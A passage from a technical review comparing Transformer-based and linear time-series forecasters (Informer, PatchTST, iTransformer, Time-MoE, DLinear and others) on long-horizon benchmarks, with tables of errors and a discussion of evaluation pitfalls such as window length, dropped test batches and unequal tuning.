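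In the most discussed test, Zeng and colleagues shuffled the values in each input window and measured how much the error grew, averaged over the four horizons. They ran it because self-attention ignores the order of its inputs unless the designer adds position information.

| Model | Exchange-Rate, shuffled | Exchange-Rate, halves swapped | ETTh1, shuffled | ETTh1, halves swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
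| Linear | +27% | +47% | +81% | +5% |
| FEDformer | 0% | 0% | +73% | +3% |
| Autoformer | 0% | +1% | +57% | 0% |
| Informer | 0% | 0% | +2% | 0% |

On Exchange-Rate, the Transformers were just as accurate when their input was scrambled, so their forecasts cannot have depended on which value came last, even though that value is the best guide to the next one. Linear's forecasts did depend on it, and scrambling raised its error at 96 steps from 0.080 to 0.133. Linear with scrambled input still had lower error than FEDformer with intact input at every horizon.

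On ETTh1, by contrast, FEDformer and Autoformer lost nearly as much accuracy as Linear, so a Transformer with a built-in treatment of trend and frequency can learn from order when the series has a clear cycle. Swapping the two halves of the window hardly mattered there, presumably because each half covers whole days and the daily cycle stays aligned. Only Informer was insensitive to order on both datasets, and it was also by far the least accurate of the four models. FEDformer and Autoformer were insensitive to order only on the series where just the most recent value matters, so the test does not show that attention loses temporal order in general.

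Position information includes a value's place in the window and its calendar time, such as the hour and weekday. When Zeng and colleagues removed the place in the window, Informer's error on Traffic at 96 steps rose from 0.719 to 1.035. Autoformer depended on calendar time instead. With both removed, its error at 720 steps rose from 0.638 to 1.300, while FEDformer's barely changed. Some of Autoformer's long-range accuracy on Traffic thus came from calendar information, which a plain linear forecaster does not receive.

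### Taking Informer apart

To find out which part of a Transformer harms its forecasts, Zeng and colleagues turned Informer into a linear model in three steps. They first replaced each attention layer with a linear layer. They then removed the other components, such as the small nonlinear networks, leaving only a linear layer and the embedding, which turns the values of all variates at one time step into a single vector. Finally, they removed the embedding. Every version had a window of 96 steps.

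| Dataset, horizon | Informer | Linear layers for attention | Embedding and linear layer | Linear layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange-Rate, 96 | 0.847 | 1.003 | 0.173 | 0.084 |
| Exchange-Rate, 720 | 2.478 | 2.102 | 2.026 | 0.763 |
| ETTh1, 96 | 0.865 | 0.613 | 0.454 | 0.400 |
| ETTh1, 720 | 1.181 | 0.902 | 1.051 | 0.515 |

Together, the simplifications cut the error on Exchange-Rate tenfold, which is hard to attribute to chance. In two of the eight settings, however, one of the simplifications raised the error, although Zeng and colleagues write that performance improves with each one. Replacing attention reduced the error in seven of the eight settings, by 10 to 29%, but never accounted for most of the excess error on Exchange-Rate. At the 720-step horizon, removing the embedding helped most on both datasets and cut the error by half or more.

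The experiment is at least as much evidence against the embedding, which merges all variates before the model has learned anything about each of them, as it is against attention. The result also does not extend to Transformers in general, because Informer was among the weakest of the five. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, the linear layer that the experiment ended with had an error of 0.400, while FEDformer had an error of 0.376 with a window of the same length.

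Two smaller experiments tested common defences of the Transformers. One was that the benchmarks are too small for such large models. Zeng and colleagues trained FEDformer and Autoformer on one year of Traffic instead of about 17 months, and the error fell in seven of eight settings. That rules out a simple shortage of data at this scale, but we can infer little from a 29% cut about training on thousands of times more data from other sources. The other defence was efficiency, since the designers of these models had put great effort into reducing attention's computational demands. On Electricity, a plain Transformer with direct output took 26.8 milliseconds per forecast, Informer 49.3, Autoformer 164.1 and DLinear 0.4.

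### The reply: patches and separate variates

The next Transformers changed what a token contains. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022) proposed PatchTST, which uses patches of consecutive time steps as tokens and treats each variate as a separate series, with the same weights for all of them. Attention over patches takes less compute, so the model can take in a longer history with the same compute. PatchTST's error fell as its window grew, so despite the earlier experiment on window length, attention along time can use a long history if its tokens are long enough. PatchTST also had a lower error than DLinear in most settings, though DLinear did better on ETTh1 at 192 steps.

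Mixing the variates cannot have been the only problem with the earlier Transformers. Zeng and colleagues also tested single series from the ETT datasets, where there is nothing to mix, and the linear models still had lower errors in most of the tests. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, NLinear had a mean squared error of 0.053, compared with 0.071 for the best Transformer.

In *iTransformer*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) represent the whole window of each variate as a single token, so attention relates the variates to each other and never operates along time. A small nonlinear network, shared by all variates, processes each one's history, and a final projection produces the forecast. Liu and colleagues argue that the Transformer's parts are sound but that forecasters had misused them. When they made the same change to other models, the MSE on Electricity, Traffic and Weather fell by an average of 44%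 for the original Transformer and 34% for Informer.

Their main comparison also covers linear models. The figures below are averages over four horizons (96 to 720 steps, or 12 to 48 on PEMS), and every model had an input window of 96 steps. Solar-Energy contains the output of solar plants, and PEMS consists of four datasets from road sensors in California.

| Dataset (variates) | DLinear | RLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer |
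|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT, four sets (7 each) | 0.442 | 0.380 | 0.381 | 0.383 |
| Exchange-Rate (8) | 0.354 | 0.378 | 0.367 | 0.360 |
| Weather (21) | 0.265 | 0.272 | 0.259 | 0.258 |
| Solar-Energy (137) | 0.330 | 0.369 | 0.270 | 0.233 |
| Electricity (321) | 0.212 | 0.219 | 0.205 | 0.178 |
| Traffic (862) | 0.625 | 0.626 | 0.481 | 0.428 |
| PEMS, four sets (170 to 883) | 0.320 | 0.514 | 0.217 | 0.119 |

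The Transformers had no meaningful advantage on datasets with few variates, and a linear model was still better on ETT and Exchange-Rate. With more than a hundred variates, the Transformers were much better. RLinear and PatchTST both normalise each window and forecast every variate from its own past, so the gap between them is a rough measure of what a nonlinear model adds for a single series: 23% on Traffic, 6% on Electricity and nothing on ETT. The gain on Traffic may be large because a four-day window does not reach back to the same weekday. A nonlinear model may detect a weekend in the window and adjust its forecast, which a linear model cannot do with fixed weights. A linear model with a longer window can copy the previous week, and the closed-form linear model with 720 hours of history averages 0.162 on Electricity, below the 0.178 of iTransformer with 96 hours.

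Liu and colleagues tested how much attention contributes to iTransformer's accuracy by removing the attention between variates and keeping the nonlinear network along time. The error rose by about 8% on both Electricity (from 0.178 to 0.193) and Traffic (from 0.428 to 0.461). This reduced model has no attention, yet both of its errors are lower than PatchTST's. When they kept the attention between variates but replaced the network along time with attention, the error on Traffic rose from the full model's 0.428 to 0.913. These results fit the earlier suspicion about attention over time, even though the paper was written to defend the Transformer. They also suggest that attention is useful for combining information from many related series, which a linear forecaster that treats each series alone cannot do.

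### Where the model steps into the future

*UrbanAI 2025 Challenge* (Gokhman, 2025) compared Linear, NLinear and DLinear with the original Transformer, Informer and Autoformer on long-range temperature forecasts. The task was "exogenous-only", meaning the models had to predict temperature from related variables without seeing its past values. The linear models again outperformed the Transformers, and NLinear was the most accurate on the training, validation and test periods. This extends the 2022 finding to a new dataset and an unusual task, but not to PatchTST or iTransformer, which the paper did not test.

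Brachet, Richard and Hudelot (2025), in *Time Series Forecasting Through the Lens of Dynamics*, try to explain why some Transformers beat linear models and others lose to them by examining how each model gets from the past to the future. They divide a forecaster's operations into processing operations, which transform data within the same period, and the dynamics operation, which takes data from the past and produces values for the future. In a linear forecaster, $W$ is the dynamics operation and the only thing learned. In Informer, the future starts as a row of zeros that the decoder has to fill in, so no trained operation maps the past directly onto the future. FEDformer starts from the mean of the window for the trend and zeros for the season. PatchTST and iTransformer end with a trained linear layer that turns their representation of the window into the forecast, so they are in effect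 linear forecasters applied to a Transformer's output.

Brachet and colleagues compared the ranks of 15 deep models with NLinear's on TFB, a public benchmark of 25 datasets. All seven models that beat NLinear ended with a fully trained dynamics step. Of the eight that lost to it, seven either lacked a fully trained step or had further processing after it. The eighth, Triformer, also ended with a fully trained step.

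The better models are also newer and differ in many other ways, so a sorted list cannot show that the layout causes the ranking. Brachet and colleagues therefore changed the layout of four weak models by adding a linear dynamics layer, and kept the architecture settings unchanged. They compared the results over 25 datasets, four horizons and two error measures. The table gives the average excess error relative to NLinear.

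| Model | Original | With linear dynamics layer |
|---|---|---|
| Informer | 33.3% | 22.8% |
| FEDformer | 39.8% | 36.0% |
| MICN (convolutional) | 17.6% | 16.4% |
| FiLM (state-space model) | 3.6% | −0.6% |

Every model improved with the dynamics layer. To check whether the gain came only from the extra weights, Brachet and colleagues also tried a similar layer that does not move forward in time. The dynamics layer was significantly better than this control for Informer and FEDformer, but not for FiLM, so the extra parameters probably explain FiLM's improvement. The dynamics layer closed only about a third of Informer's gap to NLinear and a tenth of FEDformer's, so most of the gap must have other causes. Brachet and colleagues note that fixed settings may have held the modified models back and that they could not place the new layer at the end without redesigning the models.

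Brachet and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They put a linear dynamics layer in front of three strong models, so that the Transformer corrected the forecast afterwards instead of preparing it. PatchTST and Crossformer became significantly worse. iTransformer was about as good as before in half of the cases and significantly worse on only one of the two measures. The original models were better mainly when the window was longer than the horizon. In that case, the modified PatchTST and Crossformer receive only the short preliminary forecast, not the full window. Brachet and colleagues read this as support for putting the dynamics last, but the modified models also had less information, and it is difficult to separate that effect from the effect of the layer's position.

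Brachet and colleagues' experiments cover only models trained on a single dataset. In their ICML 2026 slides, they also place Chronos in the favoured group, because its Transformer encodes the past first and the model predicts the next token last.

### Two theories of why attention loses

Such experiments compare particular models, but two theoretical papers try to prove, using quite different arguments, that attention itself is at a disadvantage against a linear map.

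Ke, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Curse of Attention*, study how gradient descent trains a small attention network. With a window $x$ whose last value is $x_d$, the network computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r \left\langle \mathrm{softmax}(x_d\, w_r\, x),\; x \right\rangle$$

Each of the $m$ neurons takes a weighted average of the window and multiplies it by an output weight $a_r$, which is positive for some neurons and negative for others. $w_r$ determines which parts of the window get the most weight in the average. Ke and colleagues prove that training moves $w_r$ in the direction of $a_r$, so neurons with a negative output weight end up with a negative $w_r$.

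Suppose the last value is 2, an earlier value is −1, and $w_r$ is −1. The last value then scores $2 \times (-1) \times 2 = -4$, and the earlier value scores $2 \times (-1) \times (-1) = 2$. After the softmax, the earlier value has about 400 times the weight of the last one, so this neuron almost ignores the last value. A neuron with a $w_r$ of 1 does the opposite. The network's forecast therefore mixes the last value with an old one, which is harmful if the next value depends mostly on the last. A linear model with a residual connection, like NLinear, avoids the problem by carrying the last value straight to the output. Ke and colleagues conclude that no number of neurons, amount of data or training time would let the attention network generalise to series whose sign changes between steps.

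The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. In the main analysis, the network has one attention layer, uses no patches and takes a single number per time step. It is also so wide that it trains almost like a linear model, a simplification known as the neural tangent kernel. The data come from a noise-free linear state-space model, in which a hidden state evolves by a fixed matrix and the most recent steps carry the useful information. A linear forecaster already has the right form for such data. The argument may explain why early Transformers did poorly on Exchange-Rate, where the latest value matters most. It does not cover models that normalise the window, cut it into patches and finish with a linear layer.

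*Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* leaves training aside and explains why linear attention stays behind a linear forecaster even with the best possible weights. Its data follow an autoregressive process of order $p$, so each value is a fixed weighted sum of the last $p$ values plus noise, and a linear forecaster with the right weights is optimal by construction. The simplified attention in the paper also outputs a weighted sum of the last $p$ values. However, it computes these weights from averages of products over the window, and such averages fluctuate from one window to the next. The forecast weights therefore fluctuate around the correct ones, while those of the linear model stay put. If $\rho$ holds the coefficients of the process, the extra error of the best single layer is

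$$\rho^\top \Delta_n\, \rho, \qquad \Delta_n \approx \frac{1}{n} B_p$$

where $n$ is the length of the context and $B_p$ is a matrix that depends only on the process. Doubling a long context therefore halves the disadvantage. The proof extends to noise that is not Gaussian, as long as it is symmetric.

Simulation results were consistent with the theorem. On artificial series of 50,000 values, the attention layer came closer to ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a linear regression, as the context grew, but did not match it. Adding layers, up to five, also reduced the error, but by smaller amounts, until it levelled off at the least-squares error.

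The paper shows that iterated forecasts of such series shrink towards the mean, which it describes as a collapse, but the best forecast shrinks in the same way. If each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, the error of an ideal forecast is 19% of the series' variance one step ahead and 88% ten steps ahead. The paper also shows that, as the horizon grows, the error of linear attention reaches any given level no later than the error of the ideal forecast, and usually earlier. It claims only that Transformers cannot substantially outperform linear models on data of this kind, and a remark in the paper rejects the reading that they cannot forecast at all.

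The theorem also assumes a single process and a linear forecaster built from that process's true coefficients. Under those conditions, recomputing the weights from each window can only add noise. If one model has to forecast many series that follow different rules, a single set of fixed weights is wrong for most of them, and adapting the weights to each window may be worth the added noise.

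## How evaluation choices change the ranking

When PatchTST and iTransformer both receive four days of history on Traffic, iTransformer has the lower average error, 0.428 against 0.481. When both receive thirty days, PatchTST has the lower error, 0.394 against 0.406. The four-day scores come from the iTransformer paper. The thirty-day scores come from the paper on PhaseFormer, a small model, and are reprinted in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026), a survey and code audit of lightweight forecasters. Window length is one of several evaluation choices that can reverse the ranking of two models.

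### Windows of unequal length

In the 2022 comparison by Zeng and colleagues, the linear models had a longer input window than the Transformers, but this advantage later shifted to other models. According to *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, 2025), iTransformer popularised a window of 96 steps for every model. Many later papers kept their baselines at that length, including linear models that need longer windows. The IRPA paper tried windows of 480 to 3,600 steps for its own model but kept all the competing models at 96.

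A 96-step input window of hourly data covers only four days, so it does not reach back to the same weekday. Ait Yahia and colleagues calculated from CycleNet's released logs that this linear model's error on Traffic falls 16%, from 0.486 with 96 steps to 0.406 with 720. That drop is larger than the spread among the six models in the PhaseFormer comparison, which all use 720 steps and lie within 8% of each other on the same dataset. A longer window does not always help. On ETTh1, CycleNet's error was 0.433 with 96 steps, 0.416 with 336 and 0.430 with 720.

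Any single input window favours some models. Abdelmalak and colleagues treated the window as a setting to tune, with five options from 96 to 720 steps, and ran twenty trials for each combination of model, dataset and horizon. PatchTST then had the best average rank of ten model variants, and DLinear ranked slightly above iTransformer. On Electricity, DLinear's error was 0.162 and iTransformer's was 0.220. Liu and colleagues had reported the opposite order with 96 steps for both models, with 0.212 for DLinear and 0.178 for iTransformer. DLinear's improvement is expected with a longer window. The iTransformer result is suspicious because the search could have chosen the same 96 steps with which Liu and colleagues reached 0.178. Twenty trials were probably too few for iTransformer, so a poor search probably explains part of the reversal.

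History length also affects comparisons between pretrained forecasters. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) tested four of them on 70 GIFT-Eval tasks, once with the history length in the benchmark's reference notebook and once with 512 steps. The shorter history raised the error of TimesFM-2.5 and Toto by 15.3% and that of Moirai-2.0 by 6.2%, but had no clear effect on Chronos-Bolt. Published score files do not record this setting, so leaderboard readers cannot correct for it.

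### The discarded batch

Test programs feed windows to a model in batches. Code derived from Informer's often drops the last batch if it is incomplete, so the test set depends on the batch size. *TFB* (Qiu, Hu et al., 2024) gives an example on ETTh2. The test period has 2,880 hours, so a 336-hour forecast can start at $2880 - 336 + 1 = 2545$ positions. A batch size of 32 drops 17 windows, and a batch size of 512 drops 497, almost a fifth of the test set. The table gives the resulting MSE for three models.

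| Batch size | Windows discarded | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.487 | 0.412 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.414 | 0.483 | 0.408 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.400 | 0.473 | 0.402 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.375 | 0.454 | 0.392 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.348 | 0.425 | 0.374 |

FEDformer is the best model on the full test set, but PatchTST is the best at batch sizes of 64 and above. The ranking changes because the evaluation drops the latest windows when they don't fill a batch, and in this test set those windows are unusually hard. At a batch size of 128, it drops 113 windows. Comparing the totals with those for a batch size of 1 gives an average error on these windows of about 1.40 for PatchTST and 0.84 for FEDformer. Dropping them removes 4% of the test set and lowers PatchTST's error by 11% and FEDformer's by 5%.

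Researchers have known about this bug for years, but it persists. Ait Yahia and colleagues checked sixteen official repositories in September 2026. Five of them (FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch) still dropped the last batch by default, as did RLinear's, which predates the first reports of the bug. The xPatch documentation explains that the default matches published baselines, and it points to separate results that keep the last batch. Many older scores come from the faulty test, so a new paper that fixes the bug has to rerun its baselines or compare its results with scores that make the baselines look better than they are.

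### Unequal tuning

If a researcher carefully tunes a new model's settings, such as the learning rate or number of layers, but leaves the baselines at their defaults, the results reflect the tuning as well as the model. The preprint *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports that DLinear's MSE on Weather at 96 steps was 0.198 with the same settings as every other model, and 15% lower, at 0.168, after a search that included the window length. With comparable searches, TimeMixer, iTransformer and PatchTST also performed about equally, although TimeMixer's own paper ranked it first throughout.

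Other differences between models are harder to see. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, changed one design choice at a time in leading models. Switching between fully shared weights and a mixture of shared and series-specific ones was enough to flip rankings. Adding or removing inputs such as calendar features greatly changed the errors. When they replaced the component credited with a model's success, such as attention between series, with a simple network, the error stayed the same or fell. If a paper changes several of these at once, its results don't show which one produced the gain.

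Comparisons with pretrained forecasters are also unbalanced because a pretrained model needs no search for settings at test time, while ARIMA and tree models depend heavily on theirs. *TempusBench* (Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues, 2026) found no standard tuning procedure in any of six existing benchmark frameworks. Its own framework runs the same automated search for every model that has settings to choose. It slides a window along the series, fits each candidate configuration on the past, keeps the one with the lowest error on the validation segments, and only then computes the test score.

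Validation data matter because choosing settings on the test set favors those that did well by chance. Suppose twenty settings of a model are equally good and their test errors differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2%. The lowest of the twenty errors will on average be 3.7% below their mean. If an equally good baseline is run only once, the new model will on average appear 3.7% better.

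Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted a linear matrix to Exchange-Rate at 720 steps and chose the ridge penalty by validation error. With six candidate penalties, the test error was 0.916. With a wider range, a stronger penalty had the lowest validation error, and the test error rose to 1.10. Choosing from the wider range by test error would have given 0.916 or less and hidden the fact that the validation period was a poor guide to the test period.

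### Averages that a few variates decide

Standardising stops variates with large values from dominating the average error. However, the standard deviation comes from the training period, so a variate that barely moved in that period can still dominate the average. If a sensor had a standard deviation of 0.1 in training and a forecast later misses by 1, the miss is ten standard deviations and adds 100 to the sum of squared errors. A more typical miss of 0.3 standard deviations adds 0.09.

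Suppose model A has an error of 0.10 on 20 of the 21 Weather variates and 2.0 on the last, while model B has an error of 0.12 on the same 20 and 1.5 on the last. The average error is 0.190 for A and 0.186 for B, so B ranks higher even though A is more accurate on 20 of the 21 variates.

The preprint's results on 14 datasets show that averages over datasets have the same weakness. Its sixth model, iPatch, adds PatchTST's attention along time to iTransformer. Rank 1 is the best.

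| Model | Average MSE | Average absolute error | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.797 | 0.494 | 3.71 |
| PatchTST | 0.738 | 0.476 | 3.50 |
| iTransformer | 0.570 | 0.426 | 3.71 |
| TimeMixer | 2,408 | 2.675 | 3.57 |
| TimeXer | 0.712 | 0.470 | 3.43 |
| iPatch | 0.604 | 0.431 | 3.07 |

iTransformer has the best average MSE, 28% better than DLinear's, but the two models tie on average rank. TimeMixer has a very high average MSE but ranks in the middle of the field, so its average must come from a failure on very few datasets. Neither measure suits every purpose. Average rank does not reflect the size of a failure, which matters to a user whose data resemble a dataset on which TimeMixer failed.

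The choice of error measure can also change the ranking. In the multivariate tasks of Goktas and colleagues, Datadog's 151-million-parameter Toto had the highest win rate of all models on CRPS, at 78.7%, but only 19.5% on the square root of the MSE. The CRPS comparison includes only probabilistic models, so the two rates compare Toto with different sets of models, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

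### Old datasets with strong cycles

The nine long-horizon benchmarks became standard around 2021. In *Seeking SOTA* (March 2026), Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues argued that much of the reported progress on them is illusory. They reason that a series with a strong, stable cycle consists of a repeating part, which almost any method can extract, and a small remainder. In their view, researchers then compete over tiny differences in how well their methods predict the remainder and present them as general advances in forecasting.

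As evidence, they compared a classical autoregressive model with 2021–2025 models on the ETT datasets. When the number of past values it used was selected automatically, the classical model's MSE on ETTh1 was 0.357 at 96 steps and 0.422 at 720, compared with 0.361 and 0.467 for TimeMixer++, a 2025 model. Some pretrained models did a few per cent better than the classical one on ETTm1. However, the table combines scores from several papers, so it has the problems described above. For example, it lists three different errors for DLinear on ETTh2 at 720 steps (0.605, 0.743 and 0.839).

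Ait Yahia and colleagues provide cleaner evidence for the same argument because they fitted every model under one protocol. They restricted a linear forecaster to predict each hour of the day only from the same hour on the previous thirty days, with the same weights for all 24 hours. For a horizon of 720, this model has 900 weights, while the unrestricted one has 518,400. The restricted model's error was 0.206 on Electricity and 0.451 on Traffic, compared with 0.203 and 0.449 for the unrestricted model. A linear model therefore learns little from these two datasets beyond how to weight past days. Those weights still matter, since the seasonal naive forecast had much higher errors (0.367 and 1.185). On Weather, a similar restriction raised the error by 9%.

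The choice of datasets can reverse the ranking. Abdelmalak and colleagues also tested their ten model variants on six simulated chaotic systems, such as a double pendulum, in which each variate strongly influences the others. The Crossformer variant with attention between variates ranked last on the standard datasets but first on the chaotic systems, where DLinear ranked last.

Saqur and colleagues propose to evaluate by type of series instead. They distinguish series with

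- a trend
- a season
- a random walk, where each value is the last one plus noise
- a changepoint, where the behaviour shifts abruptly
- a variance that changes over time
- statistical properties that themselves vary in a cycle.

Authors would state which type of series and which task a model is for, test it on that type of series, and compare it with the classical baseline that suits it. They would choose the error measure based on the decisions that depend on the forecast. Saqur and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single overall score by imagining an athlete who is good at running, cricket, football and chess. With suitable weights, the athlete's average score is higher than Usain Bolt's or Magnus Carlsen's.

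They would also add specialist systems to the baselines, such as the weather model GraphCast, which forecasts reliably up to 10 to 12 days ahead. They object that general models are said to forecast 30 days or more ahead on the Weather dataset, but this seems mistaken for the usual setup, where the longest horizon is five days.

Evaluation by type is most useful if the type predicts which model will do well, and the evidence for that is mixed. Qiu and colleagues found on their 25 datasets that linear models do well on series with a rising trend or large shifts, while Transformers do better on series with marked seasonality. The 2025 preprint checked a similar rule on Exchange-Rate, which has no clear pattern, and on a dataset of pedestrian counts, which does. PatchTST beat DLinear on both. One dataset per type at one horizon is too little to refute the rule, but the types need testing before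 anyone uses them to choose a model. TempusBench makes such tests easier because it groups its tasks by properties such as seasonality and stationarity, and its 73 new datasets were not in the pretraining data of the open models.

### Differences that may be chance

Brigato, Morand and colleagues made the most extensive check of the rankings in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026; preprint 2025). They compared eight models on 14 datasets, training about 5,000 networks to find good settings. The eight are the strongest fitted models on the most popular benchmark, plus baselines from the most active families of architectures. Slight changes to the setup or the error measure overturned the view that each new model improves on the last. Brigato and colleagues recommend reproducible searches, statistical tests, and work on the field's benchmarks before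 building more complex models.

The preprint, which covers six models and more than 3,500 networks, uses one such test, the Friedman test. It ranks the models on each dataset and estimates how often their average ranks would differ this much if all the models were equally good. Six equal models should each have an average rank near 3.5, and the actual averages range from 3.07 to 3.71. The p-value was 0.95, so equal models would produce a spread at least this large 95% of the time. iPatch has the best average rank and would have looked like the new best model in an ordinary paper.

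The preprint then compared the models in pairs with a sign test, which counts how many datasets each one wins. Only iPatch and iTransformer differed significantly, with iPatch winning on 11 of 14 datasets and a reported p-value of 0.05. The exact two-sided p-value is 0.057, and six models form 15 pairs, so one such result is likely to turn up by chance. This weakens the preprint's claim that iPatch is a proven improvement on iTransformer, but it supports the larger point about champions.

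The models may differ even if the sign test finds no difference. If one model were better on 70% of all datasets, it would have only about a 36% chance of winning the 11 of 14 needed for the test to detect the difference. The preprint reports that the models differed substantially on only two datasets, BenzeneConcentration and MotorImagery. Testing on more datasets like these would distinguish the models better than further runs on ETT.

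### What a fixed setup is good for

Shared fixed setups are usually defended on the grounds that they at least keep papers comparable. If everyone uses the same datasets, horizons and input window, researchers can copy published scores instead of retraining a dozen rival models, and others can check the result. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026), which criticises the benchmarks, accepts that this style of evaluation is reproducible. The 96-step window also began as an attempt at fairness, in the widely used code collection Time-Series-Library.

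The defence holds for the parts of a setup that define the task, such as the data, the split between training and test periods, and the horizon. It is much weaker for the window and the other settings, which belong to the model. Fixing the window at 96 shows which model is best with 96 steps of history, and few users who have two years of data need to know that. Comparability also fails in practice when papers copy scores from tests with different windows or batch sizes. A fair comparison can keep the shared task and still let each model use its best settings:

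- Use the same training period, test period and scaling for every model, and score every test window.
- Choose the window length separately for each model, and report the history that each zero-shot model received.
- Give the baselines as many search trials as the new model, and choose all settings on validation data.
- Include a seasonal naive forecast, a last-value forecast and a well-tuned linear or autoregressive model.
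- Report errors for each dataset and horizon beside the averages, and check whether a few variates decide the result.
- Test on several types of series, including data that no pretrained model has seen.
- Repeat training with different random seeds, and test whether the differences across datasets could be chance.

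## Pretrained Transformers against linear models on the long-horizon benchmarks

Zeng and colleagues tested their linear models on several datasets that the makers of pretrained forecasters used two years later, with the same four horizons and error measure. The scores can therefore be compared, even though nobody ran both kinds of model in one test. Time-MoE, which Shi and colleagues released in 2024, is the best candidate for this comparison. It was the first pretrained forecaster with more than two billion parameters, and its paper gives the error at every horizon.

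### How Time-MoE works

Shi and colleagues trained three versions, with 113 million, 453 million and 2.4 billion parameters. Each value of the series passes through a stack of layers as one token. The stack has 12 layers in the smaller versions and 36 in the largest. Instead of one small nonlinear network after the attention step, each layer has nine, called experts. Every token uses one of them, the shared expert, and a router picks two of the other eight. The router multiplies the token's vector $u$ by a matrix to get eight scores, converts them into positive shares $s_i$ that add up to 1, and keeps the two largest. If it picks experts $a$ and $b$, the output is

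$$g\,E_{\text{shared}}(u) + s_a E_a(u) + s_b E_b(u)$$

where $g$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that also depends on $u$.

Routers tend to send nearly all tokens to a few experts, so the others get little training. Shi and colleagues therefore penalise uneven use. Without the penalty, the smallest version's average error at 96 steps rose from 0.262 to 0.275. Replacing the experts with one ordinary network raised it to 0.272, so the experts reduce error by about 4%. Their larger benefit is efficiency. Compared with ordinary Transformers of the same active size, the model used 78% fewer computing resources for training and 39% fewer for forecasting.

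Shi and colleagues used about 117 billion of the 309 billion points in the training collection, because they thinned out the huge weather archives and drew every batch in fixed proportions from the different domains. They trained with the Huber loss, which equals half the squared error for small errors and grows linearly for large ones. With a threshold of 1, an error of 3 gives a loss of 2.5 instead of 4.5, so outliers have less influence on the weights.

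The model has four output layers, which forecast the next 1, 8, 32 and 64 steps respectively. For a longer horizon it forecasts iteratively, and each round uses the layer with the longest forecast that fits in the remaining steps. A forecast of 96 steps takes two rounds, of 64 and 32 steps. A forecast of 720 steps takes thirteen rounds, eleven of 64 steps and two of 8.

### The claim of a 20% improvement

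Shi and colleagues tested the model zero-shot on the four ETT sets, Weather and Global Temp, a collection of hourly temperature series. They left out Electricity, Traffic, Exchange-Rate and ILI, for which the training collection contains closely related data. They report that the model reduced MSE by more than 20% on average compared with the most competitive other pretrained forecasters.

The largest Time-MoE had an average error of 0.322 over the six datasets. Shi and colleagues report that this is 23% lower than that of the largest Chronos, 30% lower than that of Moment and 11% lower than that of the largest Moirai. The mean of these three reductions is 21%. But the most accurate of the other models was the middle-sized Moirai, with an average error of 0.347, and the reduction against it is 7%. All the models in this test were pretrained, so it does not show how any of them compares with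 a linear forecaster.

### Time-MoE beside fitted linear models

The table compares the largest Time-MoE with the two linear models that Zeng and colleagues fitted to each dataset. Each figure is the MSE averaged over forecast horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. For the last column, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Time-MoE with a single pass over the training period.

| Dataset | NLinear, fitted | DLinear, fitted | Time-MoE, zero-shot | Time-MoE, fine-tuned |
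|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.413 | 0.423 | 0.412 | 0.373 |
| ETTh2 | 0.343 | 0.431 | 0.371 | 0.334 |
| ETTm1 | 0.366 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.329 |
| ETTm2 | 0.258 | 0.267 | 0.288 | 0.277 |
| Weather | 0.254 | 0.246 | 0.256 | 0.250 |

Zero-shot, the 2.4-billion-parameter model ties with the better linear model on ETTh1 and ETTm1. Its error is 8% higher on ETTh2, 12% higher on ETTm2 and 4% higher on Weather. At 720 steps, its error is higher on all five datasets, by 4% on ETTh1 and 25% on Weather.

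Fine-tuning reversed the order on most datasets. The fine-tuned model had a lower average error than the better linear model on ETTh1 (by 10%), ETTm1 (8%) and ETTh2 (3%), and a higher one on ETTm2 (8%) and Weather (2%). Its error was lower in 13 of the 20 combinations of dataset and horizon. On Weather, the two smaller versions had lower average errors after fine-tuning (0.236 and 0.234) than the largest, and both beat DLinear. Fine-tuning also reduced error more than increasing model size did. Over all six datasets, the fine-tuned 113-million-parameter version had an average error of 0.306, compared with 0.322 for the zero-shot version with 2.4 billion parameters.

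The four ETT sets cover only two electricity transformers. ETTh1 and ETTm1 contain data from one at two sampling intervals, and ETTh2 and ETTm2 contain data from the other. Time-MoE does well on both sets from the first transformer. On the second, it leads by at most 3%, and only after fine-tuning. Results on the four sets are therefore closer to two independent results than to four.

Differences between the two papers limit what the table can show. Choosing the better linear model by test error favours the linear side, though only slightly here. NLinear alone has a lower error than the zero-shot model in 12 of the 20 settings, including all five datasets at 720 steps. The results are similar for mean absolute error, with NLinear lower on the four ETT datasets (0.315 against 0.344 on ETTm2, for example) and the two models level on Weather.

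The models also received different amounts of history. Zeng and colleagues gave the linear models 336 steps at every horizon, which is two weeks of hourly data. Zero-shot Time-MoE received 512 steps (about three weeks) for a horizon of 96 and 3,072 steps (128 days) for a horizon of 720. But the linear models learned from the dataset's whole training period, about a year of hourly readings from the same electrical transformer, while the zero-shot model had only its input window from that dataset.

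A pretrained model that ties with a fitted one is valuable to someone who has just installed a meter and does not have a year of data. The fairest comparison for that person would be a ridge regression fitted to the window alone. The window's 3,072 hours contain 2,017 complete examples of 336 hours followed by 720 more, which are probably enough for a heavily penalised fit, but neither paper includes this test.

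The table's gaps of 0.2% on ETTh1 and 0.3% on ETTm1 mean little, because discarding the last batch can by itself change an error by about 1%.

Giving the linear model a longer window matters more. At the 96-step horizon, Toner and Darlow's closed-form regression, which uses 720 steps of history, can serve as a substitute for that longer-window model.

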